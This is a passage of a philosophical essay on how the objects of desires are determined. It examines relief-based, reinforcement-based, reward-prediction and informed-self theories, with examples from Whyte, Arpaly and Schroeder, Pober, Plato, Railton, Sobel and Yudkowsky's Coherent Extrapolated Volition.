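The connection holds less widely than Baumann suggests, though. A dying woman may rationally want her grandchildren to prosper long after her death, knowing she won't be there to feel any relief or pleasure. Baumann could reply that she finds their prosperity worth choosing, and at one point he does call a wish's fulfilment satisfying or "choice-worthy". But that is a much broader idea than relief from unrest and has little to do with what Russell meant.

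Baumann considers a drug addict who wants to stop but can't. The addict may expect the next dose to be satisfying in some respect, but he believes it will do him more harm than good. Baumann says the addict is irrational both in desiring something that by his own best judgment won't satisfy him and in believing that he desires it.

The first charge is plausible, but the second is hard to accept. The addict can truthfully say "I want it, but it won't satisfy me", because he does want the drug and is right that it won't satisfy him on the whole. If he gave up either belief to be more consistent, he would know less about himself. He needs to lose the desire, whereas Moore's speaker can put things right by changing what she believes about the rain or about her own mind. So the remark about the apple sounds odd because we expect people to stop wanting what they know to be no good to them. They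 usually do, but the addict doesn't.

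## Reward-based views: the desired thing is what the agent finds, or expects to find, rewarding

In "The Normal Rewards of Success" (1991), the philosopher J. T. Whyte agreed with Russell that getting what one wants makes the desire go away. To repair Russell's theory, he added that it must do so in a way that *reinforces* the behaviour that led to it, making the person more likely to behave the same way when the desire returns. If a punch takes away a man's appetite for an apple, he won't seek another punch the next time he is hungry. If he had found an apple in the kitchen instead, he would probably go back there.

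Russell had come close to this view when he remarked that animals tend not to repeat a fall, but Whyte made reinforcement part of what determines a desire's object.

Whyte's wider aim was to explain how brain states can be about anything. On his theory, to believe that the milk is in the fridge is to be in a state that combines with one's desires to cause behaviour that would fulfil them if the milk were in the fridge. This account of belief relies on what desires are for, so it would be circular to define a desire for milk, in turn, as a state that combines with one's beliefs to cause behaviour that would get milk if those beliefs were true. To avoid this circularity, Whyte needed some desires whose objects he could identify without mentioning beliefs. He called these *basic desires*.

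Whyte didn't state his condition for basic desires formally, but Chandler (2006), in *Whyte on desire fulfilment conditions*, does it for him. In slightly simplified form, a result G is the object of a desire D if and only if:

(i) D leads the person to do something, A, which brings about G, and G then puts an end to D; and

(ii) the ending of D makes it more likely that D will cause A in the future.

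Someone who wants chocolate goes to the fridge and finds some. Getting it ends her desire, and she is more likely to try the fridge next time. A punch fails part (ii), and usually part (i) as well, because wanting an apple doesn't normally lead people to provoke a punch. Chandler's example is a glass of sour milk, which can end a desire for food. This case is harder than the punch because the hungry person chose to drink the milk, but she won't drink sour milk the next time she is hungry.

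If we read the condition as about what *would* happen, it also gives the right answer about Griffin's police force, even though the criminals they search for usually get away. An arrest, unlike an escape, would end the search and encourage the same methods next time.

Reinforcement is less good at ruling out things that pleasantly interrupt a desire without satisfying it. Suppose a hungry man with no food to hand lights a cigarette. The nicotine makes his hunger fade, and the next time he is hungry he reaches for his cigarettes sooner. The cigarette seems to meet both parts of the condition, but he wanted food. Whyte could reply that the man's hunger has only paused. But Whyte would then need a way to tell a desire that has ended from one that has paused, which is hard to do for hunger because it returns by evening even after a good lunch.

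### The unnoticed cherries and the imitation cherries

Whyte himself saw that the condition fails in two kinds of case. In one, Prema wants some cherries, and someone slips a bag of them into her handbag. She now has what she wanted but doesn't know it, so she goes on wanting cherries, and nothing she did becomes more likely in future. A result can therefore be the object of a desire without meeting the condition.

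In the other case, Prema wants to eat genuine cherries rather than imitations because she believes genuine ones are healthier. A stallholder sells her imitations, and she can't taste the difference. Her desire goes away, and she will go back to the same stall next time. Whyte's condition implies that she wanted imitation cherries.

Whyte's solution was that the object of a basic desire is whatever would, under *normal conditions*, end the desire and reinforce the behaviour that brought it about. Prema's conditions are abnormal because she can't tell whether there are cherries in her bag, or whether the ones she is eating are real. Whyte couldn't define normal conditions as the usual ones, since every stall in town might sell imitations. Nor could he define them as conditions in which people are content only when they get what they want, because we would then have to know what Prema wants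 before we could say which conditions are normal.

Instead, he appealed to better perception. The object of Prema's desire is whatever would still end it in this reinforcing way no matter how much her perception improved. With sharper senses, she would notice the cherries in her handbag and wouldn't be content with the imitations.

The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi objected in 2007 that this is circular, because we have to make assumptions about what someone wants to decide what would count as an improvement in her perception. Whyte can reply that perception improves whenever a person becomes able to tell more things apart, since this definition doesn't mention her desires.

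But it includes too much. Prema might become able to distinguish subatomic particles, and what would content her then seems to have nothing to do with what she wants from a fruit stall. Better perception might also change her desires. She now likes cherries over a wide range of acidity. With a finer palate she might accept only a narrow range, but that wouldn't show that she had wanted only those cherries before. To exclude such changes, Whyte has to say that only the abilities relevant to her desire count, and only while they leave the desire as it was. He can't identify those abilities without first knowing what she wants, so Hattiangadi's charge is right.

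Wittgenstein's example of the person who wished for an apple but was content with a pear is even harder for Whyte. She might well choose a pear the next time she feels like that. Yet she knew she was eating a pear, so sharper senses would make no difference.

### Wanting a taste

Shojaeenejad (2017), in *Success Semantics*, argues that Whyte's condition is roughly right but that Whyte applied it to the wrong desires. Eating a fake with the same taste, smell and crunch as chocolate can remove a desire for chocolate and provide reinforcement. Shojaeenejad therefore limits the condition to *immediate desires*, which are inclinations towards one's own sensations, such as a chocolate-like taste. Fakes don't raise the same problem for immediate desires, because anything that produces the taste satisfies the inclination.

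The unnoticed cherries are not a problem either. Prema's desire to have cherries goes away only if she believes that she has them, but experiencing a taste is enough to end an inclination towards it, whether or not the person forms a belief about it. A baby or a vole can like a taste and learn to seek it without having thoughts about its experiences. The same goes for wanting to scratch an itch or to stop feeling thirsty.

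This version of the theory allows a clear case of mistaken desire. Suppose a woman craves the taste of cherries but believes that she wants real cherries. She then finds that imitations end her craving just as well and that she is just as eager to eat them again. She can conclude that she had misread her motive. She made the kind of mistake Russell described and discovered it as he recommended, by observing what contented her.

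The test is fair only if she knows which cherries are imitations. Prema also went back to the stall, but only because nobody had told her what she was eating. If she found out, she would feel cheated, whereas the woman with the craving wouldn't mind. Some people would feel only partly cheated, because they want both to enjoy the taste and to eat healthily.

According to *Pleasure and Desire*, an essay on the philosophy of mind, the gut sends signals about sugar and fat to parts of the brain below the cortex, and these signals act as rewards without the person being conscious of them. If so, someone who keeps returning to an ice-cream van may be responding to fat in her stomach as well as to the taste. The condition would then have to cover bodily states that a person can't feel, as well as sensations, and she might be wrong about her craving however carefully she attended to her experience.

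A larger difficulty is that most desires aren't for sensations. People want to be cremated, or want their distant descendants to prosper, and they won't be alive to find the results rewarding. Whyte hoped to explain these desires in stages. Once we know the objects of a few basic desires, we can work out what the beliefs that guide them are about, and then use those beliefs to work out the objects of further desires.

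Chandler argues that the second stage can't begin. My belief that the corner shop is open might combine with a desire for chocolate, but also with a desire for stamps. By Whyte's rule, the belief is true in whatever circumstances would make *any* action it helps to cause successful, so to apply the rule I need to know the objects of all the desires the belief combines with. If it combines only with the desire for chocolate, I can't use it to learn anything about other desires. If it also combines with the desire for stamps, I first need to know the object of that desire, which is what I was trying to find out.

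Shojaeenejad also proposes explaining content in levels. Immediate desires determine the content of the simplest beliefs, those beliefs determine the content of slightly more complex desires, and so on. He weakens Whyte's rule as well, so that a true belief only has to make success more probable. But it isn't obvious that the lowest level can support the next. If someone wants only a certain taste, believing that the shop is open and believing that walking there will produce the taste lead her to behave in the same way, so her inclination towards the taste can't settle which of the two she believes.

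Chandler adds that acting on true beliefs often has effects a person doesn't care about. A woman who goes to the shop because of her true beliefs will get her chocolate and also wear down her shoes, but she has no desire for worn shoes.

The proposal works well for itches, thirst and cravings. It also partly supports Russell's view of Annie's case. If she was tired, her restlessness included an inclination towards feeling rested, and a nap would have ended the restlessness and encouraged her to nap again. Her desire for a ham sandwich is more complex, and the proposal has yet to explain how such desires get their objects.

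### Reward without an end to wanting

Whyte kept Russell's requirement that a desire ends when the person gets its object. This seems to be a mistake, because a person who wants salted peanuts often wants them more after eating the first one. Peanuts were still what she wanted, and she will come back for more.

The theory of the philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder doesn't have this requirement, though it is related to Whyte's approach through Fred Dretske. Chandler mentions that Dretske gave an account like Whyte's in 1988, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Schroeder's theory as a development of Dretske's. Schroeder set out his theory in 2004, and he and Arpaly defended it in *In Praise of Desire* (2014). Jeremy Pober, who proposes a rival version in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (2024), quotes their definition that to desire P for its own sake is "to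 constitute P as a reward".

*Reward* here is a technical term for whatever triggers reinforcement learning, so that what led to it becomes more likely. It doesn't have to be a prize or require any effort. In one of Arpaly and Schroeder's examples, Juan, an inexperienced dancer, takes a matching step back when his more experienced partner moves towards him, and she smiles. If his brain responds to the smile with a positive learning signal, the smile was a reward, and Juan wanted it. He probably wanted it because it showed her approval, which he wanted for its own sake.

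On this theory, a desire is a lasting feature of how a person's reward system is organised. A sleeping mother still wants her children to thrive, although nothing happening in her reward system concerns them. Pober compares the desire to a light bulb wired to a switch. News that her daughter has passed an exam flips the switch and lights the bulb, which was already there.

Arpaly and Schroeder reach this view by asking what in the brain causes the things we associate with desire, such as action and pleasure. Chemists discovered what water is in a similar way, by investigating the stuff in rivers rather than reflecting on the word "water". Schroeder proposes that the cause is a system built around dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between brain cells. Pober warns that neuroscientists dispute whether the brain structures in this system compute reward, although he thinks the general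 account of reward learning is safe.

The approach also handles a case that is a problem for the action-based theory. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man who turns on every radio he comes across, though he gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason for it. A simple action-based theory implies that he desires to turn on radios because he is disposed to do so, but that seems wrong. Arpaly and Schroeder can deny that he desires it, because being disposed to do something doesn't make it a reward.

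Learning-based theories also have a strange consequence at the other extreme. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that, on such a theory, a creature could want sunny days without being able to move or feel. Sunshine wouldn't cheer it up, clouds wouldn't bother it, and it would never do anything to get more sun. It would want sunny days because representing them drove a certain kind of learning. A defender can say that science often overturns what seems obvious about a kind of thing. But when a creature lacks every ordinary sign of desire, it is reasonable to wonder whether the theory is still describing desire.

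Moving from relief to reward changes the verdict on Annie. Her sandwich was as good as she had pictured, so it was presumably a reward, and Arpaly and Schroeder would conclude that she had wanted it, or at least its taste. Her restlessness afterwards doesn't count against this, because she no doubt also had a standing desire for sleep, which the sandwich didn't satisfy.

### Prediction error

According to Pober, a reward system continuously computes the reward the agent is receiving now and the reward it can expect a moment later. "Expect" here means only that the system produces a value, which need not involve conscious thought. The system then subtracts the reward it expected from the reward received, and the difference is the *prediction error*.

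Suppose a woman's reward system predicts a value of 8 from a cake in a bakery window, and eating it yields only 3. The prediction error is 3 − 8 = −5. A single disappointing cake might be a fluke, so the system changes its prediction by only a fraction of the error. This fraction is the *learning rate*. If it is 0.2, we get:

new expectation = 8 + 0.2 × (3 − 8) = 7.

If she buys the same cake again and it yields 3 again, the error is −4 and the expectation falls to 6.2. After ten such cakes, the expectation is about 3.5. The errors shrink as it approaches 3, so each cake changes it less.

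When she first looks in the window, the cake would give her a reward of 3, but her reward system predicts 8. Either number could measure how much she wants it. Arpaly and Schroeder identify desire with the part of the system that registers reward received, so on their view she has, roughly, a desire of strength 3 and an inflated expectation. Pober disagrees. He thinks that to desire something is to expect, by way of the reward system, that it will be rewarding. On his view she has a desire of strength 8, which drops to 7 after one cake.

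Pober explains the role of expectation with an experiment on monkeys published in 1992 by the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues. When a light blinked, a monkey could get apple juice by pressing the left of two levers. Early on, the monkeys pressed both levers rather erratically, and their dopamine systems showed a burst of activity when the juice arrived. Once they had learned the task, the burst came when the light blinked instead of when the juice arrived.

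This makes sense if the activity signals prediction errors. By then, the juice was exactly as good as the monkey's reward system predicted, so the error was zero. Nothing had predicted the light, though, so the expected reward suddenly rose when it blinked. On Pober's theory, a monkey desires juice if its reward system responds in this way to signs that juice is coming.

### Marge and the frog legs

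Pober imagines a woman, Marge, who has never eaten frog legs. She believes she will hate them, and the thought of eating them disgusts her. At a dinner party she tries some to avoid upsetting her host and finds she loves them. She happily finishes her plate, and later she orders frog legs when she sees them on a menu.

On Arpaly and Schroeder's theory, Marge wanted frog legs all along, because her reward system treated them as a reward at the first bite, which means it must already have been organised to do that. On Pober's theory, she didn't want them when she sat down to dinner but came to want them as she ate. If her reward system initially predicted a reward of 0 and each bite yielded 8, a learning rate of 0.2 would raise the predicted reward to 1.6 after one bite and 2.88 after two.

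Pober's other character, Homer, has the opposite experience. He loved Milky Way bars as a child. As an adult he buys one, and his mouth waters as he unwraps it, but he finds it much too sweet. Since it gives him no reward, Arpaly and Schroeder's theory implies that he hadn't wanted it, but Pober thinks he plainly had.

Most people would probably agree with Pober about both cases, but he admits that the cases don't refute his opponents. Arpaly and Schroeder can say that Marge had always wanted something like food that tastes of chicken, and didn't know that frog legs taste like that. Homer, on their view, wanted a certain taste he remembered and falsely believed that the bar would provide it. Marge and Homer would then be like the traveller who wants to reach the city centre and doesn't know that the line is closed.

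This reply works because Marge has eaten chicken. It is less convincing for someone who tries a fruit unlike anything she has tasted before and loves it. Arpaly and Schroeder would have to say that she already desired a flavour she couldn't have imagined. This is consistent with their view, on which a desire requires only that the flavour would act as a reward if she tasted it. But we would normally say that she was the sort of person who would like the fruit, and that she began to want it after tasting it.

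The two theories also differ on what Marge got wrong. Arpaly and Schroeder hold that she was wrong about her own desires. Such mistakes should be common, because often the only way to find out whether something is rewarding is to get it. On Pober's view, Marge was right that she didn't want frog legs and was wrong only about what eating them would be like. Homer did want his Milky Way but wrongly predicted how he would feel, as in what Gilbert and Wilson call miswanting.

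On Pober's theory, people can still be wrong about what they want. He follows Arpaly and Schroeder in distinguishing what a person believes will be rewarding from what her reward system predicts. Marge's expectation was a belief, while Homer's was a prediction of his reward system, as his watering mouth showed. Belief and prediction can conflict, as when a man sincerely believes he has no wish to see his old school again, yet feels his spirits lift whenever he passes a sign for it.

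Russell's punisher, who believes he wants to reform the wicked, may be like this. Schroeder thinks a person briefly feels a little better when expected reward rises. So if the punisher brightens at the news that his enemy will suffer but feels nothing at the news that his enemy has repented, that is evidence that he wants the suffering. This evidence avoids a serious problem for Russell's view because it doesn't depend on how the punisher's search for satisfaction ends.

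### Does the wanting come before the reward?

Pober's main argument relies on the idea that desires typically cause us to try to get things, not on intuitions about Marge. We try to get something before we have it. The part of the reward system that registers reward received responds only when the juice arrives, which is too late to explain why the monkey pressed the lever. The part that computes expected reward responds when the light blinks. So when a desire is moving someone to act, it must be activity in the expected-reward part. A standing desire is the lasting state that becomes active at such moments, so it must belong to that part too.

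The argument shows that expectation helps to cause action, but so do beliefs. Annie has to believe that the shop sells sandwiches before she sets off for it, and nobody concludes that this belief *is* her desire for one. Arpaly and Schroeder can treat expected reward in the same way, as the system's estimate of where rewards are, based on the agent's past rewards. A liking for juice could therefore send a monkey to the lever through the expectations it has produced, even if the liking is not active at that moment.

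Pober could answer that a belief about the shop wouldn't motivate Annie unless she also wanted a sandwich, whereas a prediction of reward seems able to motivate the monkey by itself. That does make the prediction look more like a desire than a belief.

Arpaly and Schroeder had considered a view like Pober's and rejected it, because predictions can be true or false and desires can't. If it rains in Boston after I predicted sun, I was wrong, but if I only wanted sun, I am merely disappointed. Pober replies with a distinction he takes from the philosopher Bence Nanay, between what a mental state represents and what we do with it. The prediction and the desire both represent a sunny day in Boston, and that representation can match the weather or fail to. They differ in how I should respond if I wake to grey skies. I should give up the prediction, but if I could control the weather, I should fulfil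 the desire by making it sunny.

The reply helps explain how a desire could contain something true or false, but it doesn't entirely remove the problem. When a cake disappoints, the reward system lowers its prediction from 8 to 7. It revises the prediction to fit the facts, which is how Pober says we should treat beliefs. The prediction also seems to be about the wrong thing. The woman at the bakery wants to eat the cake, but her reward system predicts how rewarding the cake will be.

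Pober might accept that desires change in response to facts about reward. The paper *Desire's Own Reasons* offers some support for this. It argues that considerations count for or against a desire when they bear on whether fulfilling it would satisfy the person. Someone who keeps pursuing a thing that has only disappointed them would do better to stop wanting it. The paper doesn't adopt Arpaly and Schroeder's theory, but suggests that the two accounts of how desires change are compatible. On the paper's account, a disappointing cake is a reason to want the cake less, much as a grey sky is a reason to stop believing that it is sunny. Even if the cake disappoints, the desire was still for cake.

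### Addiction

The gap between expected and received reward closes with experience for the baker's customer, but it may stay open for an addict. As Pober interprets the work of the neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson, drugs of abuse flood the reward system with dopamine, and in chronic addiction the system keeps predicting more reward from the drug than it delivers. Pober acknowledges that this is a translation, since Berridge and Robinson don't think the brain structures in question compute expected and received reward, and they explain their experiments by separating wanting from liking.

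Suppose an addict's reward system predicts a reward of 8 from each dose, each dose yields 3, and the prediction never falls. Arpaly and Schroeder would say that he wants the drug, but only as much as a reward of 3 warrants. The rest of his drive to take it comes from the faulty prediction and isn't part of his desire. This matters to them because they think people deserve praise or blame for what their intrinsic desires lead them to do. The addict is therefore less to blame than someone who takes the drug with equal determination because he wants it that much.

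On Pober's theory, the predicted reward of 8 *is* the desire, so there is no force beyond it. The addict wants the drug very much and gets little from it. Pober thinks this argument for blaming addicts less fails, but he doesn't conclude that they are fully to blame for what they do. There may well be other reasons to blame them less.

His account fits the addict who says "I want it, but it won't satisfy me", because it sets no limit on how far wanting and reward can diverge. Arpaly and Schroeder would have to correct the addict and say that he is driven to take the drug more strongly than he wants it.

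But Arpaly and Schroeder have good reason to distinguish how much someone wants a thing from how strongly he is moved to get it. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a parent who does less for a child when sleepy or in low spirits than when alert and cheerful, but doesn't want the child's welfare any less. If tiredness can make a desire less effective without changing its strength, a drug that makes a desire more effective might also leave its strength unchanged.

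Quinn's example of the man with the radios supports the same point. If the addict's doses became less and less rewarding until they yielded nothing, while his reward system continued to predict 8, he would be taking the drug because of a signal that experience can't correct. Pober can point out that the addict expects a reward and the man with the radios doesn't. But the less the prediction reflects what the drug does for the addict, the more natural it is to say that he has a compulsion, and the less it helps to call that compulsion a very strong desire.

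## The informed-self view: what a person would want if they knew more

Suppose a colleague had told Annie at eleven o'clock that people who have slept badly often mistake tiredness for hunger. She might have lost interest in the sandwich and looked for somewhere to lie down. If so, her desire for the sandwich was mistaken on the informed-self view, because a desire is mistaken if better knowledge would remove or redirect it.

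The view easily covers the traveller who wants to take a train on a closed line, since he would change his mind if he saw the closure notice. But its defenders have also applied it to cravings, careers and whole ways of life. Its oldest form implies that a man can do almost nothing he wants even if he does everything he chooses.

### Tyrants who don't do what they want

In Plato's *Gorgias*, which W. R. M. Lamb translated in 1925, Polus admires orators because, like tyrants, they can have anyone they want killed, banished or stripped of his property. Socrates answers that orators and tyrants do what they think best but hardly anything they want. His argument goes roughly as follows:

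1. When people do one thing for the sake of another, they want the second thing and not the first. A patient who swallows nasty medicine wants health.
2. What people act for is always something good. Acts such as walking, sailing or banishing someone are in themselves neither good nor bad.
3. So a tyrant who banishes a rival does it because he thinks it will be better for him.
4. He therefore wants to banish the rival if this is beneficial, and doesn't want to if it is harmful.
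5. If banishing the rival is in fact harmful to him, he does what he thinks best but not what he wants.

This doesn't yet show that any tyrant fails to do what he wants. Socrates still has to show that injustice harms the person who commits it, which he argues later.

Barney argues in *Plato on the Desire for the Good* that the trouble comes at step 4. A tyrant could accept that step if it meant that he wouldn't want to banish the rival if he *thought* doing so would harm him, the tyrant. But step 5 requires that he not want to banish the rival if doing so *will* harm him, whatever he thinks. Similarly, Annie would probably agree that she wouldn't want a sandwich that was going to do her no good, but it doesn't follow that she didn't want the one she bought.

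Plato's *Meno* (Lamb's 1924 translation) contains a similar argument. Meno says that some people desire bad things, and Socrates divides them into groups. Some know the things are bad and will harm them. But they must also know that the harm will make them miserable, and nobody wants to be miserable, so Socrates concludes that nobody desires things they know will harm them. Others think the bad things will benefit them. They can't really know the things are bad, so they belong with those who mistake bad things for good ones. Socrates says these people "are really desiring the good".

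The addict who says "I want it, but it won't satisfy me" is a problem for Socrates' claim about the first group. He doesn't want to be miserable, but he wants the drug that he knows will make him miserable. Socrates' claim about the last group has the same gap as the argument about the tyrant. People who want something because they think it is good may be wrong, and then what they want is bad.

Barney reports two examples other scholars have used to discuss this step. In one, a man who wants pepper reaches for the salt by mistake, and we might tell him, "You don't really want that!" In the other, Oedipus wants to marry Jocasta, not knowing that she is his mother. Saying that he wants to marry his mother would be misleading, but in some contexts it would also be informative. Which description is better depends on what we are trying to explain. The man's desire for pepper explains why we should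 stop him, but to explain why his hand is moving towards the salt, we also have to mention that he thinks it is pepper.

Barney solves the problem by making Socrates' claim more modest. On this version, people want things that really are good and do their best to find them. They are not satisfied with things that merely seem good, though some are satisfied with a mere reputation for justice. The tyrant is therefore trying to find what is good and failing. Barney accepts that the tyrant also has the desires he says he has, so he does what he wants in one sense but not in another.

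Brown and Shaw, in *Socrates and Coherent Desire*, defend the stronger claim that, for Socrates, what a person wants is what would seem best to him if he made his existing beliefs and desires consistent, even if he thinks something else best at the moment. They compare this to how we respond when a friend speaks scornfully of a colleague he has cherished for years. We may say "You don't really think that!" because we expect him to take it back once he considers everything else he thinks. Everyone Socrates has questioned turns out, on reflection, to want to live well and to think that injustice makes this impossible, so he infers that tyrants also want to act justly.

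This answers the charge that Socrates is just telling people what they ought to want, because he starts from attitudes they already have. But the answer depends on his confidence that everyone's reflections would lead to the same conclusions, and Brown and Shaw allow that a new case could undermine that confidence. A tyrant might think hard, become perfectly consistent, and still prefer revenge. Being consistent also doesn't guarantee that someone knows the relevant facts, such as that he is dehydrated.

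### Lonnie and the glass of milk

The philosopher Peter Railton gives the informed-self view its modern form in *Moral Realism* (1986), using the example of Lonnie, who feels miserable while travelling abroad. Lonnie longs for something familiar and craves a tall glass of milk. He is homesick but also dehydrated, which people often can't tell from how they feel. Milk is hard to digest and would make him worse. Plenty of clear fluids would soon make him better and even help with the homesickness.

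Railton imagines a second version of Lonnie, Lonnie-Plus, who has complete and vivid knowledge of Lonnie's body, history and surroundings, has unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and never chooses bad means to his ends. The test is what Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want if he were about to be in Lonnie's place. He would want Lonnie to want clear fluids, or at least to act as if he did.

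The test is what Lonnie-Plus would advise Lonnie to want, not what Lonnie-Plus wants for himself. A fully informed person has no use for more information, for example, so a test based on his own wants would imply that ignorant people have no reason to learn anything. But Lonnie-Plus can see that if he were as ignorant as Lonnie, he would do well to want to know more.

Railton calls what passes the test an *objective interest* of Lonnie's, and says that something is good for Lonnie if it would satisfy such an interest. Facts about Lonnie's constitution, his tastes and the effects of various drinks make it true that water would be good for him. Lonnie-Plus doesn't make it true. Railton compares this with someone who knows all the relevant physics and judges that a sample of uranium has a one in five chance of decaying at a certain rate. The judgement is right because the chance is one in five,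 not the other way round.

These interests can help explain how people's lives go. Another traveller, Tad, is in the same condition as Lonnie but wants clear liquids and drinks them. Tad perks up, while Lonnie stays listless. Both do what they want, but only Tad's want matches his interest. He may know about dehydration or just be lucky. Believing that a want matches an interest is not enough, since Lonnie could have been fully convinced that he needed milk and still stayed listless.

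Lonnie can also come to want the right thing without learning why. He drinks the milk and feels worse. Later, still longing for something familiar, he sees a sign for 7-Up, drinks two bottles, and feels better within hours. He drinks more that night and wakes up much improved. The next time he is ill abroad, he looks for 7-Up, a local lime soda, or even the mineral water he used to despise. After enough trips, he has a real desire for clear drinks when he feels like this, and an aversion to milk.

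This is the kind of reinforcement Whyte used to define the object of a desire, but Railton uses it to explain how Lonnie *acquires* a desire. Russell would say instead that Lonnie finds out what he had wanted from the start.

Railton argues that something like this process must exist, because creatures who never came to want what they needed would not have survived long. He expects people, on the whole, to judge their own interests better than outsiders do, and to improve with experience. But he admits that the process is unreliable. Someone can live a normal life without discovering some of his most basic interests, and his culture may teach him to want things that are bad for him.

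### Fred and the two boxes

Lonnie-Plus only gives advice. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky asks what someone else may do with such knowledge. He proposed that a superintelligent AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. His first example involves a man called Fred and two boxes.

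Fred wants a diamond that is in box B, but he thinks it is in box A, so he asks for box A. Yudkowsky calls this choice Fred's *decision*. He says that Fred's *volition* is for box B, because Fred would ask for that box if he knew where the diamond was. Giving Fred box A would follow his request without really helping him.

But there are several ways to help. A friend could tell Fred to ask for box B, let him look inside both boxes, hand him box B, or destroy box A. The friend could also quietly move the diamond into box A, so that Fred gets both the box he asked for and the diamond, or let Fred choose wrongly and learn to be more careful. All of these take account of where the diamond is, but they treat Fred differently. Looking inside the boxes lets him correct his own request, while secretly moving the diamond leaves him thinking that he guessed right.

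Knowing what someone would want doesn't settle what we may do for them. Annie's colleague may have been right that she would choose a nap if she knew more, but he could have told her so instead of bringing her a pillow. Economists who try to correct people's choices for error face the same question.

Yudkowsky defines the *distance* between a person and their informed wish by how hard it would be to explain the wish to them. Fred's wish for box B is a short distance away, since he would agree as soon as he heard where the diamond was. In a harder case, Fred decides to murder Steve and says that Steve must be stopped from hurting people. In fact, Fred hates Steve, and would be horrified by the plan if his hatred faded. Yudkowsky doesn't count the murder as part of Fred's volition, but says that reaching this conclusion takes a medium-distance extrapolation. At a long distance, Fred couldn't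 make any sense of what his informed self wanted.

Yudkowsky thinks that in everyday life we should go no further than a friend would readily agree to. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, we should accept his answer. People are bad at predicting what others would want, and too fond of interfering with them for their own good. Parents of young children are an exception to this rule.

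Yudkowsky also thinks it should be easier for a distant informed self to veto an action than to recommend one. If our far wiser descendants would probably treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, that might be a reason not to destroy the cheesecakes we have, but it would be a poor reason to fill our lives with cheesecake. This caution makes sense because a veto usually leaves other choices open, while a recommendation may commit us to a plan whose point we can't see.

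### Can one adviser know every life?

Lonnie-Plus needs only a little medical knowledge to choose water over milk, but choosing between ways of life takes much more knowledge. Suppose a woman of twenty could enter a convent or run a nightclub. Norlin (1995) describes informed-self views as requiring her ideal adviser to fully grasp, in imagination as well as in thought, the ways her life might go.

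Sobel (1994) argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that this is unworkable. The adviser can't rely on written reports, because no report fully conveys what years of prayer or of late nights are like. But if she tries out each life in turn, one may bias her experience of the next. After ten years of the nightclub, she may find the convent unbearably quiet, though she might have loved it if she had gone there first. Wiping her memory between lives would remove the bias, but she would then be unable to compare them.

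Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, raises a related doubt about whether any single point of view could contain the viewpoints of all these lives. A nun's contentment may depend on a faith that the nightclub owner finds absurd, and it's hard to see how one person could feel the full appeal of both lives at once. Sobel, quoted in Murphy (1999), points to a deeper problem, which is that the limitations the theory removes help make us value things as we do. Trust between friends, for example, matters partly because they can't see into each other's minds, and an adviser who knew everything might never need to trust anyone.

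Railton anticipates the possibility of a tie. He says that if several sets of wants appeal equally to the adviser, then several lives are equally good for the woman, and there is nothing wrong with that. His reply does not cover a case where the adviser's answer depends on which life she tried first.

Railton also points out that we can often say how a small change in belief would change someone's desires. Lonnie, for example, would no longer want to act on his craving if he learned what milk would do to him. Perhaps we could reach the fully informed person through many such changes. Railton admits that this works only if their order doesn't affect the result, which he calls "a big 'if'". Sobel's argument gives good reason to think that it does.

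Instead of relying on a single adviser, *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* suggests simulating many versions of a person, who have developed along different paths from different starting points, and letting them vote and trade with one another. This would produce a decision, but the decision would depend on who had a vote, and there is no obvious reason to think that a majority of the nuns and nightclub owners she might become would reveal what the woman of twenty wants now. The proposal is more promising if it is only a way of estimating what is good for her, because an estimate can be useful without being exact.

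Railton could reply that the facts about a person matter, not the adviser. He suggests that a good enough theory of how beliefs affect desires would let us do without the imaginary person. A more common view, quoted in *Against Utilitarianism*, an online discussion of Sobel's paper, is that an idealised response is what makes something valuable. Railton's reply helps with Lonnie, since we know which facts about him favour water, but it helps less with the convent. On his account, we identify the relevant facts by asking how the woman would respond to them if she were fully informed. If she would have no settled response, we don't know which facts to look for.

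### Correcting a desire or changing the person

Information can also remove a desire without showing that anything was wrong with it. A medical student who has spent the morning studying parasites may lose his appetite for a good lunch. What he learned is true, but few people would say it showed he was wrong to want lunch.

Railton calls this a measurement problem. Giving someone enough information to find out their interests may change those interests, just as asking people about their preferences can change their preferences. He thinks this calls for caution, not scepticism. But when a thermometer warms the water it measures, we know the water had a temperature beforehand. It's less clear that there is a fact about what a person would want if she were fully informed yet unchanged by the information.

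In Sobel's extreme version of the worry, a fully informed adviser might be so used to perfection that she would think her ordinary self better off dead. Railton tells the adviser to imagine being in the ordinary person's place, to keep her own tastes from taking over, but he concedes that she may be psychologically unable to set them aside.

The view must also explain why anyone should listen to their informed self. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, finds it attractive to link people's good to their own motives because otherwise they might have no reason to care about it. An informed self with unrecognisable tastes would bring that problem back. According to Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Rosati also objects that the view identifies a person with her present motives, although these may conflict with her ideals about what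 sort of person to be. Beaulieu replies that her ideals are among her motives. This is right, but it doesn't settle which motive the informed self should follow when a woman longs for applause and would like to be someone who doesn't.

Yudkowsky's idea of distance suggests a reasonable limit on the informed-self view. If we told Lonnie that he was dehydrated, he would ask for water and thank us. He already wanted to feel better, and he can use that aim to judge the advice. But the clerk who worked for a promotion so that he could paint might have been appalled if we had told him at the start that he would come to care more about running the office. He had no obvious reason to treat his later tastes as a correction of his earlier ones.

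### Wrong about the want or wrong about the good?

Even Lonnie may be right about what he wants. Railton says that Lonnie desires the milk, and asks whether it is also desirable for him. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and that the marriage would be unhappy. She is wrong about what the marriage would be like, but it would be odd to tell her she doesn't want to marry him.

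The informed-self view seems to work only if the mistaken desire is real, because knowledge can't remove or redirect a desire that someone doesn't have. People also don't already want everything they would want if they knew more. For example, a man might want to learn Portuguese if he knew that his firm was about to send him to Lisbon, but he doesn't want to learn it today, because he has never thought about it. So the view explains well how getting what we want can be bad for us, but not what determines the object of a desire.

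Fred seems to be an exception. It is natural to say that he really wanted box B, but only because he already wanted the diamond and wanted box A only as a way to get it. Socrates' tyrant would be like Fred if everything he did were a means to living well. But if he also wants revenge for its own sake, he wants it even if it ruins him.

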